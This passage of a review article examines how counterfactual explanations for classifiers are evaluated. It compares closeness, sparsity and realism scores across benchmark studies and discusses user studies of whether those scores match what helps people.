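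The result explains the first model only in a limited sense. It shows a recognisable change that the model accepts as the target class, but not that the model relies mainly on the features in the picture. Augustin and colleagues note that when they turned buildings into churches or stupas, three classifiers all seemed to depend most on roofs and towers. The classifiers may have that in common, but all three sets of pictures were made with the same helper, which could also explain the agreement. Running the method on a random network would show which features appear regardless of the model.

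Helpers don't guarantee realism either. Theobald and colleagues used REVISE to turn one digit into a 1 and got an arbitrary symbol to which the classifier gave at least a 99% probability of being a 1. They explain that the image generator represents unrealistic, in-between images in very thin layers of its code. The classifier's probability jumps as the search crosses such a layer, so the search stops there. To get smoother transitions, they train the classifier on the generator's code from the start. Oueslati and colleagues similarly build the classifier into the generator. Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used to inspect anybody else's classifier.

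*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes a method that in effect runs an adversarial attack on a generative model's compact representation of the image. The generator is a separate part, so users can swap in better ones as they appear. A better generator should give better pictures, but it can make faithfulness harder to judge. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining time-series models, compares changes that stay close to realistic data with changes that don't. The paper reports that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while blurring this comparison. It therefore tests the generator directly, by checking how often real observations fall within the ranges the generator predicts. Those predictions were poorly calibrated on exactly the types of data where the explanations had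 scored as most faithful.

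## Where do the measures disagree?

Two scores can rank the same counterfactuals differently because they measure the same criterion in different ways. For example, candidates A and B were equally far from the refused applicant under L1, but B was closer under L2. When two measures of realism disagree, at least one of them measures realism incompletely. Scores can also disagree because they measure different criteria that are hard to satisfy together. Moving towards people who got loans often means moving further from the applicant who didn't, so a measure of closeness and a measure of realism may disagree even when both are right. Somebody then has to decide how much of one criterion to give up for the other.

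### Ten methods on forty data sets

Brughmans and colleagues tested for both kinds of disagreement when they introduced NICE, a method for generating counterfactuals for tabular data with two classes. NICE finds the nearest past case that the model correctly places in the other class, then copies its feature values into the original input one at a time until the decision changes. It always finds a counterfactual, because copying every value would reproduce the past case.

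NICE has four versions. NICE(none) returns the past case itself. The other three choose which value to copy next by how far it moves the model's score. NICE(spars) uses only the score, which tends to keep the number of changes low. NICE(prox) also uses the distance added, and NICE(plaus) also uses the effect on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. For a 52-year-old saleswoman whom a model predicted to earn less than $50,000, NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) both raised her capital gains from zero to $5,178. NICE(plaus) also raised her age by two years, and NICE(none) made both of those changes and cut her working week from 60 hours to 50.

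Brughmans and colleagues ran these four versions and six other methods on 40 data sets. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each and picked 200 inputs to explain, which makes 160,000 attempted explanations. For every input they ranked the ten methods on each measure and calculated how strongly the rankings from different measures correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures always gave the same ranking.

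| Measures compared | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Two distances (L1 or L2, with two kinds of scaling) | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Sparsity and a distance | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Two realism measures | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.75 |

The choice of distance hardly affects a broad ranking of methods, but it can change the order of similar ones. NICE(none) and the What-If Tool both return the nearest real case from the other class, but they scale the features differently. When Brughmans and colleagues scaled by the range, as NICE does, NICE(none) had the better average rank for closeness on the neural network (5.10 against 5.34). When they scaled by the standard deviation, as the What-If Tool does, the What-If Tool ranked better (4.96 against 5.37).

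The realism measures disagree about very different methods. DiCE searches for several varied counterfactuals at once. These are its average ranks for the neural network, next to those of NICE(prox).

| Realism measure | NICE(prox) | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 4.15 | 6.61 |
| Distance to the five nearest neighbours | 3.92 | 6.92 |
| IM1 | 4.38 | 4.62 |
| IM2 | 5.41 | 4.55 |

NICE(prox) looks far more realistic than DiCE on the first two measures and slightly more realistic on IM1, but less realistic on IM2. The gap on IM2 is larger than the scores show, because DiCE found no valid counterfactual for 30% of the inputs and those failures count against it in every row. The counterfactuals it did find must have scored better than 4.55 on IM2. One possible reason for DiCE's advantage is that IM2 divides by the size of the feature values, which favours counterfactuals with large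 values.

A fifth measure also reverses the order of two methods. Some researchers expect realistic counterfactuals to remain valid when the model changes, so Brughmans and colleagues checked how many counterfactuals for one classifier were valid for the other. DiCE did better on this measure, with 76.0% of its counterfactuals for the random forest also valid for the neural network, compared with 69.6% for NICE(plaus). But NICE(plaus) did better on autoencoder error for the same forest, with an average rank of 2.88 compared with 6.43 for DiCE.

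### How failures raise the correlations

Even the modest agreement between realism measures may be exaggerated, because Brughmans and colleagues gave a method the worst rank on every measure when it found no counterfactual. Two unrelated measures would therefore agree about every such failure.

All the failures came from five of the ten methods. In the study's tables, their coverage for the neural network ranges from 49% for GeCo, a genetic algorithm, to 78% for SEDC, which replaces feature values with typical ones. For the random forest, it ranges from 39% to 72%. The paper's text gives lower figures for GeCo, 32% and 36%. The tables imply average failure rates across all ten methods of 16% for the neural network and 21% for the random forest.

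Failed methods can make two unrelated measures appear to agree. Suppose that two of ten methods fail on every input and share ninth place under both measures, which rank the other eight in random order. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is still 0.44 on average. With one failure per input instead of two, it is 0.27.

Failures alone can't explain correlations above 0.9, so the agreement between distances is real. But they could explain much of a correlation of 0.45 or 0.51. Consistent with this, every correlation in the study is higher for the random forest, where failures were more common, although the two classifiers also differ in other ways. Recalculating the correlations from successful counterfactuals alone would show whether failures raised them.

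### Realism scores for images

In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) compared realism measures on images using the scores themselves, without assigning ranks to failures. They ran five generation methods on handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, using nine network designs. For each combination, they tried to turn each of 100 images into every other class.

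They also added a measure of their own, borrowed from geography. Moran's I describes whether similar values lie next to each other on a map:

I = (n/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and x̄ is the average brightness. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixel j is one of the eight pixels around pixel i and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Two neighbours that are both brighter or both darker than average raise I, and a bright pixel next to a dark one lowers it. A 28 × 28 pixel image that is black on the left half and white on the right scores 0.94, while random noise scores about 0.

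In principle the measure can go down to −1, for patterns in which neighbours always differ. But with eight neighbours, a checkerboard of single pixels also scores about 0, because each pixel matches its four diagonal neighbours and differs from the other four, though this is still low enough to be useful. When Kareem and colleagues turned a 7 into a 3, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method left a checkerboard pattern in one corner, and its image scored 0.45, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the images from three other methods.

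Moran's I detects grainy damage, though, not whether the picture now looks like a 3. The original 7 scored 0.72, and a blurred smudge or an adversarial example nearly identical to the original would also score well.

The correlations between measures are easy to misread because a high score is good on some measures and bad on others. Kareem and colleagues use a measure called "implausibility", originally the distance from real members of the target class. For images they replace the distance with structural similarity, so a high "implausibility" score is good. This measure appears in the table as "similarity to the target class".

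| Measures compared | Sign if they agree | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 and similarity to the target class | negative | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Moran's I and similarity to the target class | positive | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The −0.07 therefore indicates very slight agreement. The 0.26 also indicates agreement, although a reader going by the name "implausibility" would take it for disagreement. All four correlations are weak. They are all statistically significant by the usual test, but with more than 12,000 images in each comparison, even a correlation of 0.01 can be.

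These figures probably understate the agreement, while the NICE study's figures are inflated for a different reason. Kareem and colleagues pooled all the images, but an autoencoder can rebuild some digits more easily than others, whichever method produced them. These differences between digits could hide agreement about which method does best on any one digit. Brughmans and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking the methods separately for each input.

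The average scores are harder to explain away. Here are some for MNIST. C-Min-Edit and PIECE both search using an image generator, and Alibi-CF is a version of Wachter's search.

| Method | IM1 (lower is better) | IM2 (lower is better) | Similarity to the target class (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Alibi-CF | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
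| PIECE | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| C-Min-Edit | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The prototype method is the most realistic by IM1 and the least realistic by the other three measures, including IM2, which comes from the same paper as IM1 and the method itself. The same happens on CIFAR-10. A researcher who reported only IM1 would have recommended the prototype method.

### What realism costs

Better measures can quantify any conflict between closeness and realism, but they won't remove it. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one of them. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto frontier. The average ranks shown here are from the NICE study, with closeness measured by range-scaled L1 distance and realism by autoencoder error.

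| Method | Closeness, neural network | Realism, neural network | Closeness, random forest | Realism, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE(prox) | 1.72 | 4.15 | 1.63 | 4.13 |
| NICE(spars) | 1.86 | 4.07 | 1.63 | 4.10 |
| NICE(plaus) | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.16 | 2.88 |
| NICE(none) | 5.10 | 3.10 | 4.56 | 2.91 |
| What-If Tool | 5.34 | 3.11 | 4.88 | 2.93 |
| DiCE | 4.85 | 6.61 | 5.50 | 6.43 |

For the neural network, the four versions of NICE form the frontier. Going from NICE(prox) to NICE(none) improves realism by about one place and worsens closeness by more than three. Brughmans and colleagues describe the same frontier for the random forest, but in their table NICE(plaus) dominates NICE(none), and NICE(spars) dominates NICE(prox). The margins in realism are only 0.03 of a place, far below the 0.15 they require for significance. When realism is measured by distance to the five nearest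 neighbours, NICE(none) is clearly back on the frontier (1.77 against 2.54 for NICE(plaus)). The choice of realism measure therefore also affects which methods count as reasonable compromises.

The table also shows that some bad scores don't come from a trade-off between closeness and realism. DiCE is worse than NICE(plaus) on both, so it didn't gain closeness by giving up realism. It may have gained variety, which neither column measures.

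Bobek and colleagues compared their method, DANCE, on 140 data sets with a version that lacked its penalty for breaking the usual links between features. The penalty improved realism by about 20% but lowered the model's probability for the desired class by 10%. It changed closeness little, but it made the counterfactuals less sparse and less varied, since changing one feature now meant changing those that depend on it.

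That last result seems to conflict with the NICE study, in which sparsity and distance rose and fell together. The difference may come from how Bobek and colleagues measure closeness. They use cosine distance, which compares the proportions between feature values and ignores their overall size. If income and debts were an applicant's only features and both doubled on the scale they use, the cosine distance would be zero.

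### Keeping several candidates

Wachter's search combines its criteria in a weighted sum, and many later methods add further terms to it. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, object that the weights are difficult to choose in advance, and that a weighted sum can arbitrarily reduce many reasonable answers to one. Their method, MOC, keeps four scores apart:

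- how far the prediction is from the desired range
- Gower's distance from the original input
- the number of features changed
- Gower's distance from the nearest real case

MOC is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidates, mixes and mutates their feature values, and favours those that no other candidate dominates. It also favours candidates whose features differ from the others', even if their scores are similar, because a user may have preferences that the scores don't capture. It returns a set of counterfactuals instead of a single one. The paper *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package that includes MOC, points out that users can weigh the criteria after seeing what is available.

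The loan example illustrates this with a new candidate, E, who is the nearest of the five past applicants who were approved and has an income of 42 and debts of 11. The last column gives the mean L1 distance from each candidate to the three nearest approved applicants, counting the candidate's own record if the candidate is a past applicant.

| Candidate | L1 from the applicant | L2 from the applicant | Distance from approved applicants |
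|---|---|---|---|
| A (40, 10) | 8 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| B (36, 6) | 8 | 5.7 | 15.3 |
| C (55, 12) | 25 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| E (42, 11) | 11 | 10.0 | 4.3 |

E dominates C because it is closer to the applicant and more typical of those approved. Under L1, A also dominates B, so the Pareto set contains only A and E. The applicant could choose between A, a raise of 8, and E, a slightly larger change that leads to a more typical profile. Under L2, B is the closest of the four, so it is back in the Pareto set. Using a Pareto set means the user doesn't have to choose weights, but someone still has to choose the measures, and that choice determines whether the applicant is shown B.

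Dandl and colleagues tried MOC on a 22-year-old woman in the German Credit data who had asked for a loan of 5,951 over 48 months. The model gave her a 41% probability of being a good risk, and they asked for at least 50%. MOC returned 136 counterfactuals, of which only 82 reached 50%. It could keep the other 54 because validity is just one of its four scores, and a candidate that misses the target may still be closer to the applicant than every candidate that reaches it. For the same reason, no candidate can dominate the unchanged applicant, whose distance is zero. All 82 valid counterfactuals shortened the loan, and most also reduced the amount. Their consistency suggests that the length of the loan mattered a great deal, which a single counterfactual couldn't have shown.

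Few applicants would read 82 counterfactuals, so Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, reduce the set to one. They collect candidates from several generation methods and discard those that are invalid or change forbidden features. They then remove every dominated candidate, meaning one that another candidate beats on at least one criterion and at least matches on the rest. This shrinks the set by about 80% on average. Finally, they pick the candidate nearest to a hypothetical ideal that has the best available value on every criterion.

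Choosing the counterfactual closest to an ideal point can give a different answer from a weighted sum. Suppose three counterfactuals score (1, 10), (10, 1) and (6, 6) on two criteria, where lower is better. The ideal point is (1, 1). The third counterfactual is 7.1 away from it and the other two are 9 away, so the method picks (6, 6). A weighted average would never pick it, because it averages 6 under any weights, while the better of the other two averages 5.5 or less.

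The ideal-point method still depends on a judgement, because it treats the criteria as equally important and needs them on a common scale. Recording the second criterion in units a tenth as large would change the scores to (1, 100), (10, 10) and (6, 60), and the method would pick the second candidate.

Hypervolume is the usual score for comparing whole sets of counterfactuals. It measures how much of the space between the frontier and a chosen worst point a set covers, so a larger value is better. *P2CE* (2026) uses it to compare its own method with two others on average distance, largest distance and number of changes. One of the others, MAPOCAM, guarantees Pareto-optimal results. It covered more volume than the paper's own method but also tended to produce outliers. All three objectives measure closeness, so a set can be optimal on them and still contain applicants unlike anyone in the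 data.

### What a single score loses

Many readers of a results table want to know which method won, and a composite score tells them. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, define one as

score = validity / average distance

The measure was designed for explanations that highlight important features, not for comparing ways of generating counterfactuals. If small changes to the highlighted features often alter the decision, those features are probably important to the model's decisions, so dividing by distance makes sense.

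The formula makes much less sense as a general score for counterfactuals. The table applies it to Bilkhoo and colleagues' German Credit results, on the assumption that the exact baseline was always valid.

| Method | Validity | Average distance | Validity / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 84% | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| FeatureTweak | 52% | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| ECCCo | 79% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Exact baseline | 100% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

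The baseline ranks last on distance even though it finds the nearest valid counterfactual its rules allow, while FeatureTweak ranks second despite failing on nearly half the inputs. This is partly because the distances leave out failures, but including them wouldn't necessarily help, since a failed counterfactual that has barely moved also lowers the average. The formula also doesn't include realism, so an adversarial example, which changes the decision at almost no distance, would beat every method in the table.

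Bobek and colleagues combine more criteria by drawing them as the spokes of a wheel. On each spoke they mark 1/R, where R is the method's average rank on that criterion, then connect the marks and measure the area inside:

area = ½ · sin(2π/N) · Σ 1/(Rᵢ · Rᵢ₊₁)

N is the number of criteria, and the last spoke is next to the first. Each term multiplies the values for two neighbouring criteria, so the area depends on their order. Suppose a method ranks first on two of four criteria and fourth on the other two. Its area is 0.78 if its two strengths are next to each other and 0.50 if they are opposite. A second method with an average rank of 1.8 on every criterion has an area of 0.62 in any order, so it scores below the first method when those strengths are neighbours and above it when they are opposite.

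Bobek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend putting conflicting criteria next to each other. They add that all the criteria conflict in their case, so no order is obvious. Their wheel also has one spoke for the share of counterfactuals that change the decision and another for the model's probability of the desired class. These two measures are highly correlated, so a method that is good at getting the desired decision benefits twice.

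### Methods that choose their own test

DANCE has the largest area and the best realism of the eight methods in that comparison. But the realism score is the same penalty that DANCE minimizes during its search. The penalty is based on dependencies that an algorithm learned from the data, and the other methods didn't have access to it. The result shows that DANCE works as designed, but not that its counterfactuals would be more realistic by another measure.

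Brughmans and colleagues recognised the same bias in their own study. NICE(plaus) was the only one of the ten methods that optimized autoencoder error, so they added the other realism measures as a check. NICE(none), which returns a real person's record, scored as more realistic than NICE(plaus) on all of them, even though the two had been close on autoencoder error. However, the distance to nearest neighbours may also be biased towards NICE(none), if the real person's record counts as one of the neighbours.

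A method doesn't always score best on the distance it minimizes. Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, tested four generation methods on five data sets, with a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network for each. DiCE's search minimizes L1 distance divided by the MAD. On the Adult census data with the neural network, its counterfactuals were much closer than the prototype method's by plain L1 (2.01 against 12.86), but twice as far away by MAD-scaled L1 (5.74 against 2.84). This reversal is much bigger than any between distances in the NICE study, which scaled by the range or the standard deviation, so the high correlations among its four distances don't guarantee that MAD-scaled L1 will agree with them.

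Moreira and colleagues' main conclusion is that metrics alone are a poor guide to quality. Growing Spheres, which searches outward from the input, produced the closest counterfactuals on both of the data sets with only numeric features. On the diabetes data with the decision tree, its average L1 distance was 0.04, compared with 0.63 for DiCE. Yet one of its counterfactuals required a 34-year-old woman to turn 39 to avoid diabetes. Wachter's method required her to turn 81, have ten more pregnancies and nearly double her body mass index.

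They rate DiCE the best overall because it leaves unchangeable features alone, which they call plausibility and most of the literature calls actionability. For the same woman, they set DiCE not to change her age or pregnancies, and it suggested reducing the thickness of a skin fold from 33 to 9.9. She could hardly follow that advice directly, and skin thickness may only be a symptom of what causes diabetes. The comparison is also uneven, because only DiCE was given information about which features to leave alone, while Growing Spheres was not.

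They also conclude that the type of model makes no difference to the counterfactuals, which doesn't fit their own table. On the breast cancer data, Growing Spheres changed an average of 1.7 features for the decision tree, 7.4 for the forest and 12.1 for the neural network. Wachter's method and the prototype method each have the same six closeness and sparsity figures for all three models. If the counterfactuals depend on the model, these figures should not match to two decimal places. The searches may have ended at the same points regardless of the model, or there may have been a mistake in the experiment.

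Software can also cause hidden differences between methods' results. Two of the methods Kareem and colleagues tested required one programming framework, and three required another. They converted one network's weights for use in both frameworks but trained every other network separately in each. On CIFAR-10, the two copies of a network differed in accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from differences between the models they explained.

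### What a shared benchmark can fix

Benchmark libraries try to prevent such problems by supplying the methods, data and measures in one package. CARLA, which appeared in 2021, was among the first and is one of the most widely used. According to *CEL*, it made comparisons much easier but left researchers free to vary the models being explained, how the data was prepared and the rules about which features may change. Two papers could both use CARLA and still get results that weren't comparable.

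*CEL* holds those choices constant. It covers 14 methods and 18 data sets, scales every numeric feature from 0 to 1, and trains the same types of model on the same five splits of the data. It also applies the same definitions of validity, closeness, sparsity and realism to every method. Even so, the ranking of the methods depended on the measure. Among those that explain individual decisions, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals and DiCE the sparsest. Counterfactuals from PPCEF and CCHVAE were almost always valid and lay in dense regions of the data, but those from CADEX were closer. This is good evidence that the trade-offs are not just a result of inconsistent experiments.

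Testing methods under the same rules can still favour some of them. *CEL* scores realism with a normalizing flow, the same type of model that guides the search in PPCEF, Wielopolski and colleagues' method. Two of PPCEF's inventors also worked on *CEL*. This overlap can't be the whole reason for PPCEF's good score, because CCHVAE uses a different kind of generative model and also did well. But ranking the methods by distance to real cases, or by IM1, might give a different order, as it did in the NICE study.

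Standard rules can also hide a weak result. For models that predict a number, *CEL* requires each method to raise the prediction by 20% of the target's range. Both methods it tested on this task missed by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is half the required increase. *CEL* calls one of them, Wachter's, the clear choice for regression, but this is true only in comparison with the other.

Measured validity also depends on the target class. If a data set has more than two classes, *CEL* tests only one pair of them. Kareem and colleagues tested all the pairs and found that PIECE succeeded in 27% of its attempts on MNIST, but could turn 79% of the images into at least one other digit. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts and a 7 into a 6 in 9%, so a benchmark that used only the first pair would give PIECE about six times the validity of one that used only the second.

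## Do the scores match what helps people?

A computer can calculate all the scores described so far without anybody reading the counterfactual, so they don't directly measure whether it helps a reader. "Help" can mean several things. The refused loan applicant may find candidate A satisfying. The applicant may understand the lender's model well enough to predict that it would also refuse a friend with an income of 50 and debts of 25. Or the applicant may be able to do something new, such as get the loan. Researchers measure preference with ratings or choices, understanding by asking people to predict a model's decisions, and action by how well people perform a task.

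Few generation methods have been tested with users. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of 100 counterfactual methods, which found tests with users for only 21% of them and comparisons between methods for only 7%. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers explainable AI as a whole and found that about 0.7% of papers include a test with people. That count includes many papers that make no claim about human readers, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline since 2021. Of the 237 papers that did make such a claim, 56% tested it on people.

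Many of the existing tests are also weak. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment that split 20 machine-learning experts across ten conditions, two in each.

### Scores and ratings

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether common scores predict what people think of a counterfactual. They trained classifiers on three data sets to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method and chose 85 with varied scores. Each of 167 people rated 12 of them, so each counterfactual had about 24 raters. The raters judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers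 averaged the five answers to get an overall rating.

They compared the ratings with seven scores. Five appeared in earlier sections: the number of features changed, the L1 distance from the original, the distance to the five nearest real cases, the product of two models' probabilities for the target class, and the trust score. The other two were diversity, which is higher when the changed features are unrelated, and completeness, which is higher when the counterfactual changes the features that mattered most to the model's prediction.

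Only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating across all 85 counterfactuals. Its correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in the rating. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Those six may look weaker than they are, because opposite patterns in different data sets partly cancel when the data are pooled. For mushrooms, four scores, including the number of changes and both distances, had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail or the overall rating. For obesity, most correlations were positive, reaching 0.37 to 0.52 for diversity, completeness and the trust score. For heart disease, no score had a significant correlation with any rating.

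The signs are hard to interpret because the rating scale ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", so a low number was a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scale, and their table of averages looks unreversed. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87. If high numbers were good, people would have rated the explanations worse on understandability than on satisfaction, which is unlikely.

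Yet they interpret the correlations as if high ratings were good, concluding from the negative correlations for mushrooms that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. If the ratings were not reversed, these correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes, and the correlation of 0.307 means that counterfactuals with better trust scores got worse ratings. They may have reversed the ratings for the correlations but not for the table, in which case their reading is right. Each correlation is equally strong either way, so we can safely conclude that the scores predicted the ratings poorly.

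Combining the scores didn't reliably help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and tested each on counterfactuals it hadn't been trained on. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. In their detailed example, which predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest reached 0.33 with three scores, and predictions got worse with more than three or four.

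These failures are partly due to the small amount of data. There were 25 counterfactuals for heart disease, so each model learned from 20 and predicted the other five. With so little data, a model can easily do badly even if the scores contain useful information, and the best of 127 attempts can do well by luck.

The study also could not test whether validity matters to people, because every counterfactual was valid. All the counterfactuals came from one method, so they may have varied less in realism than counterfactuals from several methods would have. Within a single data set, the study had a good chance of detecting only large correlations, of 0.5 or more. Individual raters agreed little with each other, and even the averaged ratings were only modestly reliable, which limits how well any score could have predicted them.

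### Closeness and people's choices

In a pilot study, Choudhury and colleagues asked 20 people to choose between two counterfactuals, instead of rating them, for each of 20 imaginary loan refusals. One counterfactual was closer by L1 distance scaled by each feature's range, and the other was closer by a distance weighted by how hard the researchers thought each feature was to change.

People's choices matched the unweighted distance in 63.81% of cases and sparsity in about 69%. Choudhury and colleagues treat this as evidence that the usual scores are inadequate, since random choices would match half the time. But they deliberately picked pairs on which the unweighted distance and their own weighted distance disagreed. If one counterfactual had been closer by both distances, people might well have chosen it more often. The weighted distance failed more clearly, matching only 36.29% of choices.

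The participants' comments help to explain why. One would rather have moved from a private employer to the government than ask for a smaller loan, although the weights treated the smaller loan as the easier change. Participants also disagreed. When two ranked the five features by how willing they were to change them, one put credit score next to the loan amount and the other put it at the opposite end.

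A second study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. Forty-one people completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they made 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. In the second, the researchers tested three hypotheses with new scenarios.

| Hypothesis | Test | Result |
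|---|---|---|
| People prefer the counterfactual that is closer by their own weights | 15 choices between that one and the one closer by unweighted distance | people chose it 80.2% of the time |
| People have a limit for each feature | 9 scenarios in which the interviewer kept increasing a change | people switched or refused beyond some point |
| People prefer round numbers | 10 choices between an exact and a rounded change | 50.64% chose the rounded one |

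The result for personal weights is the strongest, because the weights came from one set of choices and predicted another. Only two of the 41 people chose the unweighted option most of the time. People also gave practical reasons for their limits. One said that raising their income by more than 20% would require a new job, and another wouldn't consider a credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of punctual payments. A distance formula with no upper limit would treat such changes as large but still possible.

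Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings into a rule that discards any counterfactual exceeding a personal limit, then chooses the closest of the rest by personal weights. The rule predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%). Those 32 scenarios were the only ones, out of 369, in which the researchers judged both options to be within the person's limits, and they came from the same interviews the rule was based on. With so few choices, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%.

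Both studies measured what people said they would be willing to do. The loans were imaginary, and nobody had to earn more money or wait for a credit score to rise. The experiments support Budde and colleagues' proposal to ask people about difficulty before generating advice, but they don't show that people would follow the advice.

### Learning from a counterfactual

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) measured performance with an online game called the Alien Zoo. Players feed a pack of ten aliens, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows or shrinks depending on how good the diet is. Players don't know that more of plant 2 helps only when combined with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

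The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw their last two diets and, for each, a counterfactual diet that would have worked better. One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other received only diets that appeared in the model's training data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more because its counterfactuals represented real cases. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74, after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave the same answers throughout.

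The group with the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs, but the difference appeared only in rounds 11 and 12, and the groups didn't differ significantly over all 12 rounds. The reported p-value for round 11, 0.012, also doesn't seem to be corrected for comparing 12 rounds. Multiplying it by 12 gives 0.14, which would leave only round 12 as clear evidence. The result is still surprising because the researchers predicted the opposite.

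The players who fed their aliens better did not rate the feedback as significantly more helpful after the game, and they were not significantly better at identifying which plants mattered. The two groups' average helpfulness ratings were 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. The group with the closest counterfactuals correctly judged an average of about 2.9 of the five plants and the other group about 3.2, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing.

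Other experiments have found the reverse, with higher ratings but no better performance. *ACTER* (2024) describes a method that explains why a system that learns by trial and error failed, by showing which earlier actions would have avoided the failure. In a user study about car crashes, people rated these counterfactuals as more useful, detailed and actionable than explanations that suggested no action, and felt more confident after seeing them. But people did not diagnose or correct the failures any better.

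Delaney and colleagues review several studies of understanding, which had mixed results. Warren and colleagues tested a simulated app that advises people whether they are fit to drive after drinking. People predicted the app's advice for new cases better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. But van der Waa and colleagues found no such benefit for a simulated app that advises diabetics on insulin, and people followed that app's advice even when it was wrong. An explanation can do harm if it makes people trust a mistaken system, even if they rate the explanation highly.

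Reviewers disagree about what one of the earliest experiments, by Lim and colleagues in 2009, found. According to Delaney and colleagues, every type of explanation it tested improved performance, but Kuhl and colleagues write that people who received what-if explanations did no better than people who received none.

### Two meanings of plausible

Kuhl and colleagues explain the Alien Zoo result by distinguishing two meanings of psychological plausibility, similarity and probability. A counterfactual can seem plausible because it differs little from what actually happened, as in David Lewis's closest possible worlds, or because it is likely given what the person already knows.

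The realism scores in earlier sections estimate probability from a data set, not from what the reader knows. New players of the Alien Zoo know nothing about alien diets, so a diet from the training data seems no more probable to them than any other. They can only judge how similar it is to the diet they chose, which makes the closest counterfactual the most plausible to them. In the loan example, a loan officer who has read thousands of applications might find candidate C the most plausible because it matches a past applicant, while a first-time applicant might prefer A because it is more like their own situation.

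Kuhl and colleagues didn't ask players how plausible the diets seemed, so this explanation is untested. Their other suggested explanations are that a small change may make people feel they only just missed a better result, which could motivate them to improve, and that a large change is harder to take in.

If the explanation is right, realism should matter more when people know the subject well. Delaney and colleagues provide some evidence for this with handwritten digits. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing program and 50 digits that a neural network had misread. The students had to edit each image so that the network would label it correctly, for example by changing a 5 that it had read as a 3. Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' edits for each digit and compared the result with counterfactuals from four generation methods.

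The students changed the images much more than three of the methods did. Only REVISE, which uses an image generator, changed them by a similar amount. Half the students were told to make the smallest possible edits, and even they changed the images more than those three methods did. In a smaller test, five people edited 30 hurried sketches of everyday objects. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, the people added rotor blades, while the methods altered a few pixels or failed.

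Delaney and colleagues conclude that people aim for a typical member of the correct class. Their realism scores for the digits only partly support this. In the table, confidence is the network's average certainty about its label when parts of the network are switched off at random. The table uses a version of the local outlier factor (LOF) in which higher is better.

| Who made the counterfactual | Confidence (higher is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | LOF (higher is better) |
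|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Wachter | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Prototype | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

The students' drawings score best on confidence by a wide margin and on IM1 by a narrow one. They rank third on LOF, where REVISE is far ahead despite ranking last on confidence and IM1. If human drawings are the standard, LOF is a poor measure of realism for these images. Averaging the drawings may also have made them look more typical than any one student's work. Averaging can't explain the large edits, though, because an averaged image is never farther from the original than the individual drawings are on average.

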